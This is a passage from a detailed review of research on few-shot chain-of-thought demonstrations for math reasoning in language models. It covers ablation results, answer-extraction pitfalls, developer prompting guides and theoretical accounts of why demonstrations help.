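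The same demonstrations lowered PaLM's score to 14.3, less than half of the 31.0 it got with standard prompting. PaLM also did much worse with shuffled names (25.7) than with irrelevant ones (47.7), whereas text-davinci-002 did slightly better with the shuffled names. The relative importance of the names' order and relevance can therefore differ between models.

Flan-PaLM's results are less clear on Bamboogle than on GSM8K. All seven ablations lowered its Bamboogle score, by 2.9 to 7.6 points, but none of these losses is convincing with only 125 questions. The losses also aren't independent, because all seven are measured against the same score with intact demonstrations. If that score were high by luck, all seven ablations would look like losses.

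### Whether newer models need demonstrations at all

Cheng and colleagues tested whether intact demonstrations still help. They used instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Ministral-8B and two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. They evaluated the models on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box.

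In most cases, the stronger models did at least as well without demonstrations as with eight chosen from the training data. The seven selection methods tested included random choice, similarity to the test question, and Fu and colleagues' rule of taking the solutions with the most steps. Varying the number of demonstrations occasionally helped Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K, but only by about 0.2 points, or three of the 1,319 questions. On MATH, nearly every set of demonstrations lowered their accuracy.

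LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the smaller, newer LLaMA3.2-1B gained from demonstrations. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them, although it is less than a quarter of the size of LLaMA2-7B. A model's training seems to matter more than its size, as with PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

Perhaps the standard solutions don't help these models because they are too simple. To test this, Cheng and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. The new solutions generally did better than the standard eight demonstrations. In a few settings they also beat the instruction alone, for example when Qwen2.5-72B was given six of Qwen2.5-Max's solutions on MATH. Mostly, though, they only restored the performance lost with the standard demonstrations.

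Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, made a similar comparison on GSM8K with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mathstral is a model that Mistral trained for mathematics. The scores are averages over ten random choices of demonstrations, in percent correct:

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
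| Question alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Eight demonstrations from GSM8K | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| The same, with instructions on answer format | 74.2 | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| Eight demonstrations the model wrote, given the question alone | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |
| Eight demonstrations the model wrote, thinking step by step | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

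Demonstrations from GSM8K lowered Mathstral's score by about ten points. They raised Llama's score 12.5 points above its score with the question alone, but the one-line instruction raised it slightly more. That instruction had also produced most of the gain for text-davinci-002 in 2022.

Adding GSM8K demonstrations lowers Qwen's score by less than the paper's text suggests. The text gives Qwen's best score with demonstrations as 83.4%, five points below its score with the question alone, but the paper's table includes a score of 87.6% with four demonstrations, only one point below.

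The demonstrations that the models wrote themselves did much less harm. For Qwen and Llama, those written with the step-by-step instruction raised accuracy slightly above what the instruction alone achieved. The largest gain was three points, for Llama with 16 demonstrations. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that human-written solutions force a model to adopt an unfamiliar style. GSM8K's solutions are also quite short, so a model that imitates them may leave out steps it would normally write.

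### How answer extraction changes the comparison

Some of the disagreement over whether demonstrations help comes from scoring scripts that take the last number in the output as the answer. These scripts misread more answers when the prompt has no demonstrations. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the model correctly boxed a walking speed of 6, but the script took a 12 that came later in the text.

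In the first comparison, only the scores without demonstrations were corrected, which gave prompts without demonstrations an unfair advantage. When the corrected scoring was applied to all the prompts, the stronger models still did no better with demonstrations.

They also used the uncorrected script to test which parts of a demonstration helped it extract the answer. They first blanked out the question, then the solution as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage, eventually to about the level without demonstrations. Much of the benefit came from making the answers easier for the script to find, so these scores alone don't show that the models needed the demonstrations' reasoning.

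Extraction can also make demonstrations look worse than they are. In GSM8K's own solutions, four hash marks come before the final answer. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same outputs in two ways: with a rule that looked for this marker, and by asking the model to state its final answer as a single number. Qwen2.5-7B's scores were:

| Demonstrations from GSM8K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
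| Accuracy by the marker rule (%) | 3.0 | 14.7 | 52.8 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
| Accuracy by asking for the answer (%) | 86.9 | 85.8 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 84.5 |

Adding 15 more demonstrations seems to raise accuracy by 78 points when it is measured by the marker rule, but accuracy falls slightly when measured by the other method. With one demonstration, the marker rule found no valid answer in 96.5% of the outputs because Qwen didn't use the marker. Adding format instructions almost closed the gap between the two methods, even with a single demonstration.

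A corrupted demonstration can also lower measured accuracy by making the model less likely to copy the answer format. Ablation studies should therefore report how many outputs had no readable answer. Otherwise, some of the accuracy loss attributed to the corrupted reasoning may come from formatting.

### Whether strong models ignore demonstrations

Cheng and colleagues argue that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations. Their main evidence is another set of ablations, on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They kept the demonstrated questions and instructions but altered the solutions by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most settings, accuracy didn't fall significantly. The 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced than with the intact solutions.

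Shuffling all the words damages the examples far more than anything Wang and colleagues did. One shuffled solution, about two people assembling a 360-piece puzzle, begins "they Kalinda is 6 pieces a read", and no model could learn a method from that. The result shows that Qwen2.5 didn't need readable solutions, and that unreadable ones didn't make it write nonsense.

But it can't show which features of a demonstration are useful, because the intact demonstrations hadn't improved accuracy in the first place.

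Other results show that the models do use demonstrations to some extent. Demonstrations lowered Mathstral's score by ten points, which couldn't have happened if it had ignored them. Cheng and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5 did better with solutions from stronger models than with the standard ones, and that Ministral-8B sometimes copied overly simple reasoning. Their format results also support this, since a model has to use the demonstrations to copy their answer format.

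A model that can solve a problem by itself may still follow a readable solution in the prompt. If the solution is nonsense, the model has no method to follow and uses its own. This would explain why damaged solutions can work as well as intact ones, or better if the intact ones encourage a worse method than the model's own.

#### The same accuracy with different errors

Demonstrations also affected LLaMA3.1-8B's answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same with and without them, but the result changed on 183 questions, about 14% of the test set.

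The model got 183 of the 1,319 questions wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with them, and 91 questions were in both sets. If the errors had been unrelated, only about 25 questions would have been in both (183 × 182 / 1,319). The larger overlap suggests that some questions are hard for the model whatever the prompt, while for others the prompt can determine whether it answers correctly.

Decoding was greedy, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. But they don't prove that the model learned anything from the demonstrations, because even a trivial change in a prompt can alter a long answer. One could measure this effect by adding a blank line, or neutral text as long as the demonstrations, and counting how many results change. If the number were also close to 183, the content of the demonstrations would probably explain few of the changes.

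#### What low attention can show

The other evidence for the claim comes from attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues plotted the attention weights of one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B for a single GSM8K question. The weights from the generated tokens were low on the demonstrations and higher on the instruction and the test question. Averages over all the heads in each layer looked similar.

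Low attention weights can add up. If the demonstrations contain 800 tokens and each receives a weight of 0.0005, each one would look negligible on a plot, but together they would receive 40% of the attention.

Information from the demonstrations can also reach the answer through the test question. The question comes after the demonstrations, so attention in the lower layers can carry information from them into the question's tokens. The tokens the model writes can then get this information from the question without attending to the demonstrations. A better test would block attention to the demonstrations from both the question and the answer and check whether the answers change.

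### Where demonstrations still help

Two reports from 2026 found that demonstrations can still make a difference. *MGSM-Pro* tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on grade-school problems in many languages. Eight demonstrations raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on the original problems, but by more than five points on average when the problems contained irrelevant information. They also helped, though less, when the problems had different numbers.

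On GPT-OSS, the demonstrations worked about as well with irrelevant information as without it. Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that Codex did better when the demonstrations included some. The gain on GPT-OSS may therefore come from showing an ordinary solution to this kind of problem rather than from showing how to ignore irrelevant information.

The researchers tested demonstrations thoroughly only on GPT-OSS 20B, because the other models often did worse with them, so this result isn't evidence that reasoning models benefit in general. It does show that testing only on the original problems can miss a benefit that appears when the problems get harder.

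The other report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), is the developers' account of a base model, which hasn't yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. According to the developers, both the quality and the length of demonstrations can change base models' scores substantially. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, longer demonstrated solutions generally raised accuracy, although the effect varied by model. These results resemble those from 2022 and 2023 more than Cheng and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned models, even though the base models are from 2026.

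For harder problems, the developers left out the demonstrations because demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons. They let each model determine the length of its reasoning and sampled many answers to each question. But GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so much worse without demonstrations that their scores were a poor measure of their abilities.

### Long reasoning traces as demonstrations

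Standard demonstrations contain a few lines of reasoning, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, so longer and better demonstrations might suit it more. *From Harm to Help* tested this with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, retrieving the solved problems most similar to each test question.

The researchers tested three Qwen3 models and two that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they had learned from its outputs. The benchmarks were AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every model did worse with demonstrations on both benchmarks:

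| Loss of accuracy compared with no demonstrations | One demonstration | Three demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | roughly 6 to 16 points | up to 35 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a loss of 6 to 16 points equals about two to five problems, and its exact size is uncertain. The evidence that there was a loss is stronger, because all five models lost points on both benchmarks.

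An unfamiliar style can't be the main cause for the two distilled models, since they had learned from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. The length of the demonstrations may contribute. For AIME, the traces averaged 6,142 tokens and the written answers another 751, so three demonstrations take up about 20,700 tokens of a context that held at most 32,000. That leaves roughly 11,000 for the test question and the model's own work, which may not be enough for a hard competition problem. A control with equally long but unrelated text would help separate the effects of length and content.

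#### Copying and failed transfer

The paper describes two ways a demonstration can mislead a model. In the first, which it calls semantic misleading, the model treats two problems as the same because their wording is similar, and copies steps that don't apply.

In the paper's example, the demonstration problem is to find two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, that are as close together as possible. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question also uses the digits 1 to 8 but is about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model reused the two groups and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

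This conclusion is correct, although the researchers treat it as a mistake. A number is divisible by 11 if its two alternating digit sums differ by a multiple of 11. Here the digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves only 0 and 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so both sums must be 18. The copied reasoning omits this argument and the second condition for divisibility by 22, that the last digit must be even. The example still shows that the model copied the step.

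In the second type, the model fails to transfer a useful strategy. One demonstration turns a rule about neighbours into an explicit list of forbidden pairs. The test question has 16 chairs in a row and says that nobody may have neighbours on both sides, so two people can sit next to each other but three can't. Listing the forbidden groups of three chairs would have helped, but the model didn't do this and wrongly assumed that no two people could sit next to each other.

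This mistake could also count as copying, because the rule against pairs comes from the demonstration. The two types therefore overlap, and a few selected examples aren't enough to measure how much each contributes to the loss.

#### Removing the demonstration before the answer

If the model copies from a demonstration, removing it partway through might help. The researchers divide the process into two stages. For a question x and demonstrations D, the model first writes its reasoning z and then its answer y:

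p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

The demonstrations can do harm at either stage. In *two-step inference*, the model writes its reasoning with the demonstration in the prompt, then answers from the question and that reasoning alone, which replaces the last term with p(y | x, z).

Two-step inference was tested on two of the models. It did better than an ordinary prompt with one demonstration, so some of the harm from the demonstration must occur at the answer stage. It still did worse than using no demonstration, which suggests that the demonstration also made the reasoning worse.

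A more elaborate method, Insight-to-Solve, has the model compare the two problems, write down which strategies might carry over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the demonstrated reasoning. On AIME 2025 it did better than no demonstration. It also processes the test question three times, so a fairer comparison is with three independent attempts and a majority vote. In percent correct:

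| Model (AIME 2025) | No demonstration | Majority of three attempts | Insight-to-Solve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 |

On AIME, the advantage over voting is 1.3 to 2.7 points, which is less than one problem. On GPQA Diamond, it is at most 0.2 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation, so these results are only weak evidence that the models learned a strategy from the demonstrations.

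### What developers advise

DeepSeek evaluated R1 without demonstrations because it had found that they could lower the model's scores. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to older reasoning models such as o3, recommends starting without examples and adding a few only if the output has to meet more complex requirements. It suggests examples of inputs and desired outputs, and warns that results may be poor if the examples don't closely match the instructions. It also advises against asking these models to think step by step, since they do so anyway. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its current models, has no advice on demonstrations.

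Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, is more positive about examples. It recommends using a few to control format, tone and structure, and says they also improve accuracy. It adds that worked examples influence how Claude reasons about similar problems, and that each should consist of a problem, the method and the expected answer. However, it recommends a general instruction to think thoroughly rather than a detailed plan written by the user.

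Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says that examples make prompts more reliable if they come with clear instructions. It describes them mainly as a way to control the output's format, phrasing and scope.

None of these guides gives measurements, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments. They also cover many tasks besides mathematics, which may explain why they recommend examples more often than the math results would justify. For instance, examples can help a model follow a particular report layout even if they don't improve its reasoning.

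The losses in *From Harm to Help* don't show that Anthropic's advice to use examples that closely resemble the real task is wrong for Claude, because the experiments used much smaller models. A short statement of the method is also very different from thousands of tokens of someone else's reasoning, and Anthropic recommends varied examples as well, so that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

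### Models without published ablations

No published ablation of demonstrated steps appears to cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The closest evidence comes from smaller or older models, and includes the check with invalid steps on ChatGPT and GPT-4, Cheng and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-72B, and Chung and colleagues' tests of mismatched rationales on Qwen3-14B.

Researchers can't rerun the classic experiments unchanged on the newest models. Those experiments used standard prompting as a baseline, in which the model answers without reasoning first. Claude Fable 5.2 has no setting that turns its reasoning off, and OpenAI tells developers who ran its earlier models without reasoning to use low reasoning effort on GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 also doesn't accept a temperature setting, so researchers couldn't use greedy decoding and would need to run each prompt several times.

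A new experiment could instead use the score without demonstrations as its baseline, on a task that the model can't already do, as Zhou and colleagues did with base-9 addition.

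## What the ablations show about why demonstrations help

An ablation can show that a model uses some feature of its demonstrations, but not how that feature helps. Demonstrations with rationales might raise accuracy in four ways.

The model might *learn a procedure* for solving such problems from the examples and apply it to the new question. Or it might already have the ability from training, and the demonstrations only prompt it to use that ability by showing which task and format the user wants. Researchers call this *elicitation*. The model might also *imitate* surface patterns, such as phrases, layout and typical numbers, whether or not they contribute to the answer. Finally, demonstrations might make the model write more before it answers, which gives it *more computation*.

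### What each explanation predicts

If the model learns a procedure from the demonstrations, wrong steps should teach it a wrong one. If the demonstrations elicit a skill the model already has, wrong steps should do little harm as long as the task is recognisable, but an irrelevant rationale, such as one about Patricia's hair, might signal the wrong task. If the model imitates the demonstrations, it should reproduce any flaw that is easy to copy. If only the amount of writing matters, wrong, irrelevant and shuffled steps should work as well as intact ones of the same length.

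| Steps | Learning a procedure | Elicitation | Imitation | More computation | Main findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Large loss | Little loss | Similar errors in the output | No loss | On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 lost nine points and GPT-4 almost nothing; on base-9 addition, added wrong sums removed most of the gain |
| Irrelevant | Large loss, unless both questions need the same method | Large loss | Off-topic output | No loss | On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 lost the whole gain and Flan-PaLM none of it; on base-9 addition, swapping rationales between questions cost GPT-3.5 about 30% of its gain |
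| Shuffled | Large loss if steps depend on each other | Little loss, unless order is part of the format | Disordered output | No loss | Text-davinci-002 lost most of its gain, probably in part because numbers no longer matched their descriptions; Flan-PaLM lost nothing |
| Longer | Gain only from useful steps | Little change | Longer output | Gain from any extra text | Useful steps mostly helped GPT-3.5; irrelevant facts hurt it on base-9 addition |

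The extra computation from writing out steps can't fully explain why demonstrations help. text-davinci-002 did worse with rationales about the wrong question than with no rationales, even though they were roughly as long as the intact ones. Still, LaMDA gained almost nothing when the reasoning came after the answer, so writing it first was essential for that model.

Extra text before the answer can also hurt performance. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) suggests that a rationale makes it harder for the model to learn from the demonstrations by putting distance between them and the answer. When the researchers moved the rationales to the start of the prompt, ahead of the demonstrations, and asked for a direct answer, performance rose substantially.

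Imitation explains the harm from bad demonstrations better than the benefit of good ones. Text-davinci-002 copied off-topic rationales and disordered wording, but copying phrases can't produce the right total for a new problem. The model also didn't copy invalid logic, so it can't have been imitating everything in the demonstrations.

The elicitation account fits most of the results in the table, partly because it is vague about what counts as format. Wang and colleagues count relevance and order as part of the format that demonstrations convey. Under that definition, elicitation is compatible with large losses from shuffled steps, but it would also have been compatible with small ones. Wrong steps are a better test because the elicitation and procedure-learning accounts predict opposite effects.

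### The argument from invalid demonstrations

The case for elicitation that Wang and colleagues make can be set out in five steps:

1. If a model learned how to reason from its demonstrations, invalid demonstrations would make it reason badly.
2. With invalid demonstrations, it still reasons well most of the time.
3. So it did not learn how to reason from its demonstrations.
4. The only other place it could have learned this is its training.
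5. So the ability came from training, and the demonstrations called it up.

Their own conclusion is slightly weaker. They say that the model learns only a limited amount about how to reason from demonstrations, at least on the tasks they tested, and that learning to reason from a prompt remains possible.

The first step is the most doubtful, because a model might learn from demonstrations that make sense and rely on its training when they don't. Invalid demonstrations would then do little harm even if valid ones teach the model something. The ablation therefore shows that text-davinci-002 didn't need to learn the logic from its demonstrations, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned something from them.

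The invalid rationales still show much of a procedure, since they combine the question's numbers one step at a time and carry each result forward. A model could learn that procedure and choose the right operations itself.

With invalid demonstrations, text-davinci-002 lost 27% of its gain. It may have been learning that part from the valid steps. But invalid steps may also make the task less clear, so the loss is compatible with elicitation too.

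The instruction to think step by step provides better evidence for elicitation. It gave text-davinci-002 most of the gain on GSM8K without any examples, so the ability must have come from training. Flan-PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K barely changed under any of the seven ablations, which also suggests elicitation.

#### Unfamiliar arithmetic

The argument is much weaker for tasks the model can't already do. GPT-3.5 could hardly add in base 9 without demonstrations, and most of the gain from adding them disappeared when their sums were wrong, as one would expect if the model was learning the procedure from the prompt.

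Elicitation may still explain this result, because GPT-3.5 could have been trained on base-9 addition and needed the demonstrations to recall it. Only a test with an invented procedure could rule this out.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, came close to such a test. They gave Qwen3-235B three-digit sums with × in place of +, so that the demonstrations seemed to show wrong multiplications. The measured influence of the operator signs on the output was high at first and gradually fell as they added demonstrations, up to 50. When they instead used a random mixture of wrong operators, the influence grew.

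Consistent examples thus seem to have led the model to treat × as addition. But it could already add, so it only had to learn a new meaning for a familiar symbol. The demonstrations also contained no rationales, and a symbol's influence isn't the same as accuracy.

#### Ignoring what the demonstrations show

Wang and colleagues point out that their result can also be read as a weakness in the models. If demonstrations define the task, then invalid ones define it as writing invalid reasoning, and a model that writes valid reasoning has failed. They worry that models may rely too much on what they already know and ignore unusual information in the prompt.

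They therefore suggest using their ablations to estimate how much a model already knows about a task. A small drop in performance would mean that it knows a lot. To find out whether models can learn to reason from a few examples, they recommend benchmarks on which the models have little prior knowledge.

### Inferring a hidden task

The idea that demonstrations identify a known task has a mathematical form. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that each document in the training data has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, it does the same:

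p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum combines the answers from all the tasks the model has learned, weighting each by the task's probability given the prompt. Adding n demonstrations multiplies the weight of an alternative task, relative to the true one, by exp(n × r). Here r is the average log of the ratio between the probability the alternative task assigns to a demonstration and the probability the true task assigns to it. If the true task predicts the demonstrations better, r is negative and the alternative's relative weight shrinks towards zero as n grows.

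Suppose that a model gives base-9 addition a probability of 1% before it sees any demonstrations, and decimal addition 99%. These figures are invented, but they show how the probability of base 9 would change:

| Each demonstration is | After one | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 times as likely in base 9 | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 times as likely in base 9 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
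| Half as likely in base 9 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Clean demonstrations would be like the top row, and adding stray decimal sums would move them towards the bottom row, where every extra demonstration makes things worse. At the highest noise level, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell as demonstrations were added, but the fit isn't exact because a single demonstration at that level did slightly better than none.

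Invalid solutions to word problems might do little harm for a related reason. People rarely write solutions that are illogical throughout but reach the right answer, so a model should assign this task a low probability. The most similar common text is an ordinary worked solution, which has the same wording, numbers and layout. By contrast, a question followed by a solution to a different problem might resemble a page of unrelated exercises, and a model that inferred this would write about something other than the question.

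#### What the theory derives

Neither of those explanations has been proved. Xie and colleagues analyse demonstrations with an input and a one-token answer, but no rationale. They prove that predictions approach the best possible as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, if the true task is among those in the training data and the demonstrations distinguish it clearly enough from the others. They also assume that the model fits its training data perfectly and that the text is generated by a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical process.

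If the tasks are too similar to tell apart, the remaining error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each demonstration. Longer demonstrations help because every token, including those in the question, is evidence about the task. This may help explain why a demonstration with a flawed rationale can still work.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. The models failed to learn from demonstrations when the training text came from only one concept, or when the test concepts weren't in the training text. The theory therefore supports elicitation but doesn't cover prompts that teach something new.

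Large models may not follow this kind of inference exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Under this property, a model's current prediction equals the expected value of its prediction after more examples. If a model's predictions drift in a foreseeable direction, it isn't weighing tasks as the formula describes, although the formula could still be a useful approximation.

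### Learning one step at a time

A second group of theories treats a rationale as a chain of small tasks. Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought*, write the whole task as a composition of L functions:

f(x) = f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)))

A demonstration shows the result of every step, not only the last one. To write a given step, the model first finds the results just before and after that step in each demonstration. It then infers the rule that connects them and applies it to its own latest result. In base-9 addition, for example, one rule adds the digits 6 and 7 to get 13, and the next turns 13 into "write 4 and carry 1".

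Li and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can do this when each function is a layer of a simple neural network. Their proof assumes that part of the transformer can already solve linear regression problems. For a two-layer network with d inputs and k hidden units, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the larger of d and k, but without the steps it grows with d × k. With ten inputs and eight hidden units, ignoring constant factors, that is 10 with the steps and 80 without them.

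They also trained small GPT-2 models on such functions, which separates the benefit of reading steps from that of writing them:

| What the model reads and writes (d = 10, k = 8) | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reads and writes the steps | The small model learns the function from about 60 demonstrations |
| Reads the steps but writes only the answer | Only a model with twice as many layers learns it |
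| Reads and writes only answers | Even the larger model doesn't fully learn it from 100 demonstrations |

The functions were new in every prompt, so the models had to learn them from the demonstrations. The demonstrated steps therefore provided information, and writing out steps gave a small model extra computation. The results show that a transformer can learn a procedure from a prompt, but these models had been trained on exactly this format, unlike a language model trained on ordinary text.

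#### Consequences for spoiled steps

If a model learns each step from pairs of results, breaking those pairs should harm performance most. Stray sums in base-9 demonstrations break them, as does shuffling numbers and wording. This prediction follows only informally from the theorem, which covers only intact demonstrations.

One of the experiments by Li and colleagues resembles an ablation. In six-step chains, they replaced every result that a given step didn't need with a random number. The model's error on that step didn't change, so the model had learned to ignore the irrelevant results. GPT-3.5 was much less able to ignore irrelevant sentences in base-9 demonstrations, probably because each result in the artificial chains had a fixed position, whereas GPT-3.5 had to work out which sentences to skip.

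*A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) explains the effect of putting the reasoning after the answer. If the model writes the intermediate result first, the error in each of the two steps has its own limit, which depends on only one function. In the more realistic case, the total error is about as large as the larger of the two. If the explanation comes after the answer, the model has to get the whole composition right at once, and the advantage disappears. This matches the result on LaMDA, although the proof concerns idealised predictors.

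#### Familiar and unfamiliar steps

Tong and colleagues combine the idea of separate steps with that of identifying a task. For a solution with K steps, numbered from 0, they derive a limit on the error:

error ≤ Σ O(exp(L_k²)) × E_k

E_k is the largest error the model makes at step k on the kinds of prompt it saw in training. L_k measures how sharply the error can change between those prompts and the new one, and it is large when the demonstrations leave the task unclear. For example, Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris could mean "capital" or "largest city", but Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul can only mean "largest city". Ambiguity has a large effect in this formula because raising L_k from 1 to 2 multiplies the exponential factor by about 20.

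A rationale should therefore help if it divides the problem into familiar, clearly specified steps. Tong and colleagues tested this on seven-digit addition with a Llama model they had trained to add six-digit numbers. Demonstrations that reduced the problem to a six-digit addition and other easy steps greatly improved accuracy. Demonstrations whose steps still required seven-digit addition led to lower accuracy than including no demonstrations with rationales, and adding more of them lowered it further.

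The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the model had also been trained on 500,000 examples of the easier method and might have done badly with any other method.

The formula gives an upper limit, and a higher limit doesn't mean that accuracy must fall, so the formula doesn't predict the effect of wrong or shuffled steps. The proof also uses a straight line from one prompt to another, although there is no text halfway between two prompts.

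*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies reasoning length in a simple attention model that repeatedly refines its solution to a regression problem. More rounds of reasoning can help, make no difference or do harm, depending mainly on how varied the training tasks were. The demonstrations determine how quickly the error falls and how low it can go. This fits the finding that accuracy stops rising at some number of steps, but the theory concerns how long the model reasons, not how long the demonstrated solutions are.

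### Wrong steps or wrong answers

Another theory makes a prediction that the ablations can test directly. Cui, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, object to treating steps separately, since a real model can look back at the question and all earlier steps. In their model, each demonstration has a question x, one intermediate step z and an answer y, all of them numbers or lists of numbers. The predicted answer for a new question x with estimated step ẑ is

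ŷ = (1/D) Σ yᵢ × [a × (xᵢ · x) + b × zᵢ × ẑ]

where D is the number of demonstrations. Each demonstrated answer counts for more if its question and step resemble the new ones, and a and b are the weights on the two resemblances. Because the question keeps some weight, the model can partly make up for a mistake in its own step.

Cui and colleagues conclude that, for every setting of the model, random errors in the demonstrated steps do more harm than random errors in the answers. Errors in the answers tend to average out over many demonstrations, while errors in the steps distort the resemblances. But under their formula for the best weights, b is zero when (d − 1) × σ² = 2, so wrong steps can't affect the result in that case. Here d is the number of values in a question and σ² is the natural noise in the answers.

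The ablations mostly suggest the opposite. Text-davinci-002 kept most of its gain on GSM8K with invalid steps, and on MultiArith mismatched answers hurt its performance much more than mismatched rationales. The theory assumes many demonstrations with independent, random errors. A typical prompt has eight demonstrations, and when all their answers contradict the reasoning, the errors can't average out because they all show the model the same pattern.

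### Evidence from inside the model

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internal activity for signs of whether demonstrations add an ability or call up an existing one, which accuracy can't show directly.

The task used a grid of fruit names, such as four rows of four, and gave the model a list of the fruits visited on a random walk over the grid. From this list alone, the model could in principle work out which fruits were neighbours. It then saw a few pairs of fruits two steps apart in one direction, and had to name the fruit two steps in that direction from a new starting point. Each demonstration was a complete problem of this kind with the fruits in different places, so the model couldn't copy the answer.

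Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in all three Qwen3 models in the main experiments. The demonstrations helped even when they used a grid of a different shape.

The researchers next trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell which fruits were neighbours. The probe did about equally well with any number of demonstrations from 0 to 32, so the model had mapped the grid even without demonstrations but hadn't used the map well.

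To test whether demonstrations increased the use of the map, researchers erased it from the model's internal activity and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer. As a control, they erased an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map caused a larger drop than the control did, and the difference was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations. Demonstrations also moved the map to a different part of the model's internal activity, where later layers could perhaps read it more easily.

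This supports elicitation, because the demonstrations made the model rely more on information it already had. But that information came from the test question rather than from training, and the demonstrations may also have taught the model how to use such a map. Matsutani and colleagues say that the map accounts for only part of the improvement and shortcuts such as ruling out candidates also contribute. The demonstrations had no rationales, so the result applies only indirectly to chain-of-thought prompting.

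Causal experiments on reasoning itself are less advanced. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copied the outputs of selected attention heads into runs without chain-of-thought on 32 SVAMP cases. In one case, the output probability under study rose from 20.6% to 54.5%. The same method could show where the model uses the validity of the steps, if copying activity from a run with intact demonstrations corrected the answers in a run with invalid ones. No published study appears to have done this.

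### Prompting compared with training

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* is the closest fine-tuning counterpart to the prompt ablations. The researchers took solutions written by QwQ, a reasoning model, and altered them in various ways. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on four math benchmarks.

The original model averaged 54.2% and the one trained on intact solutions 66.3%. (The paper gives the original average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.) Training on solutions with wrong final answers gave 63.1%, or 74% of the gain. The other averages, in percent correct, were:

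| Change to the training solutions | Smallest share changed | About two thirds | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%) | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%) | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 (33%) | 52.0 | 44.5 |
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5 (20%) | 62.0 | 2.7 |

The paper describes the third change as inserting steps, but the new steps replaced original ones, so the solutions stayed about the same length. Removing every word typical of reflection, such as "wait", still gave 63.0%.

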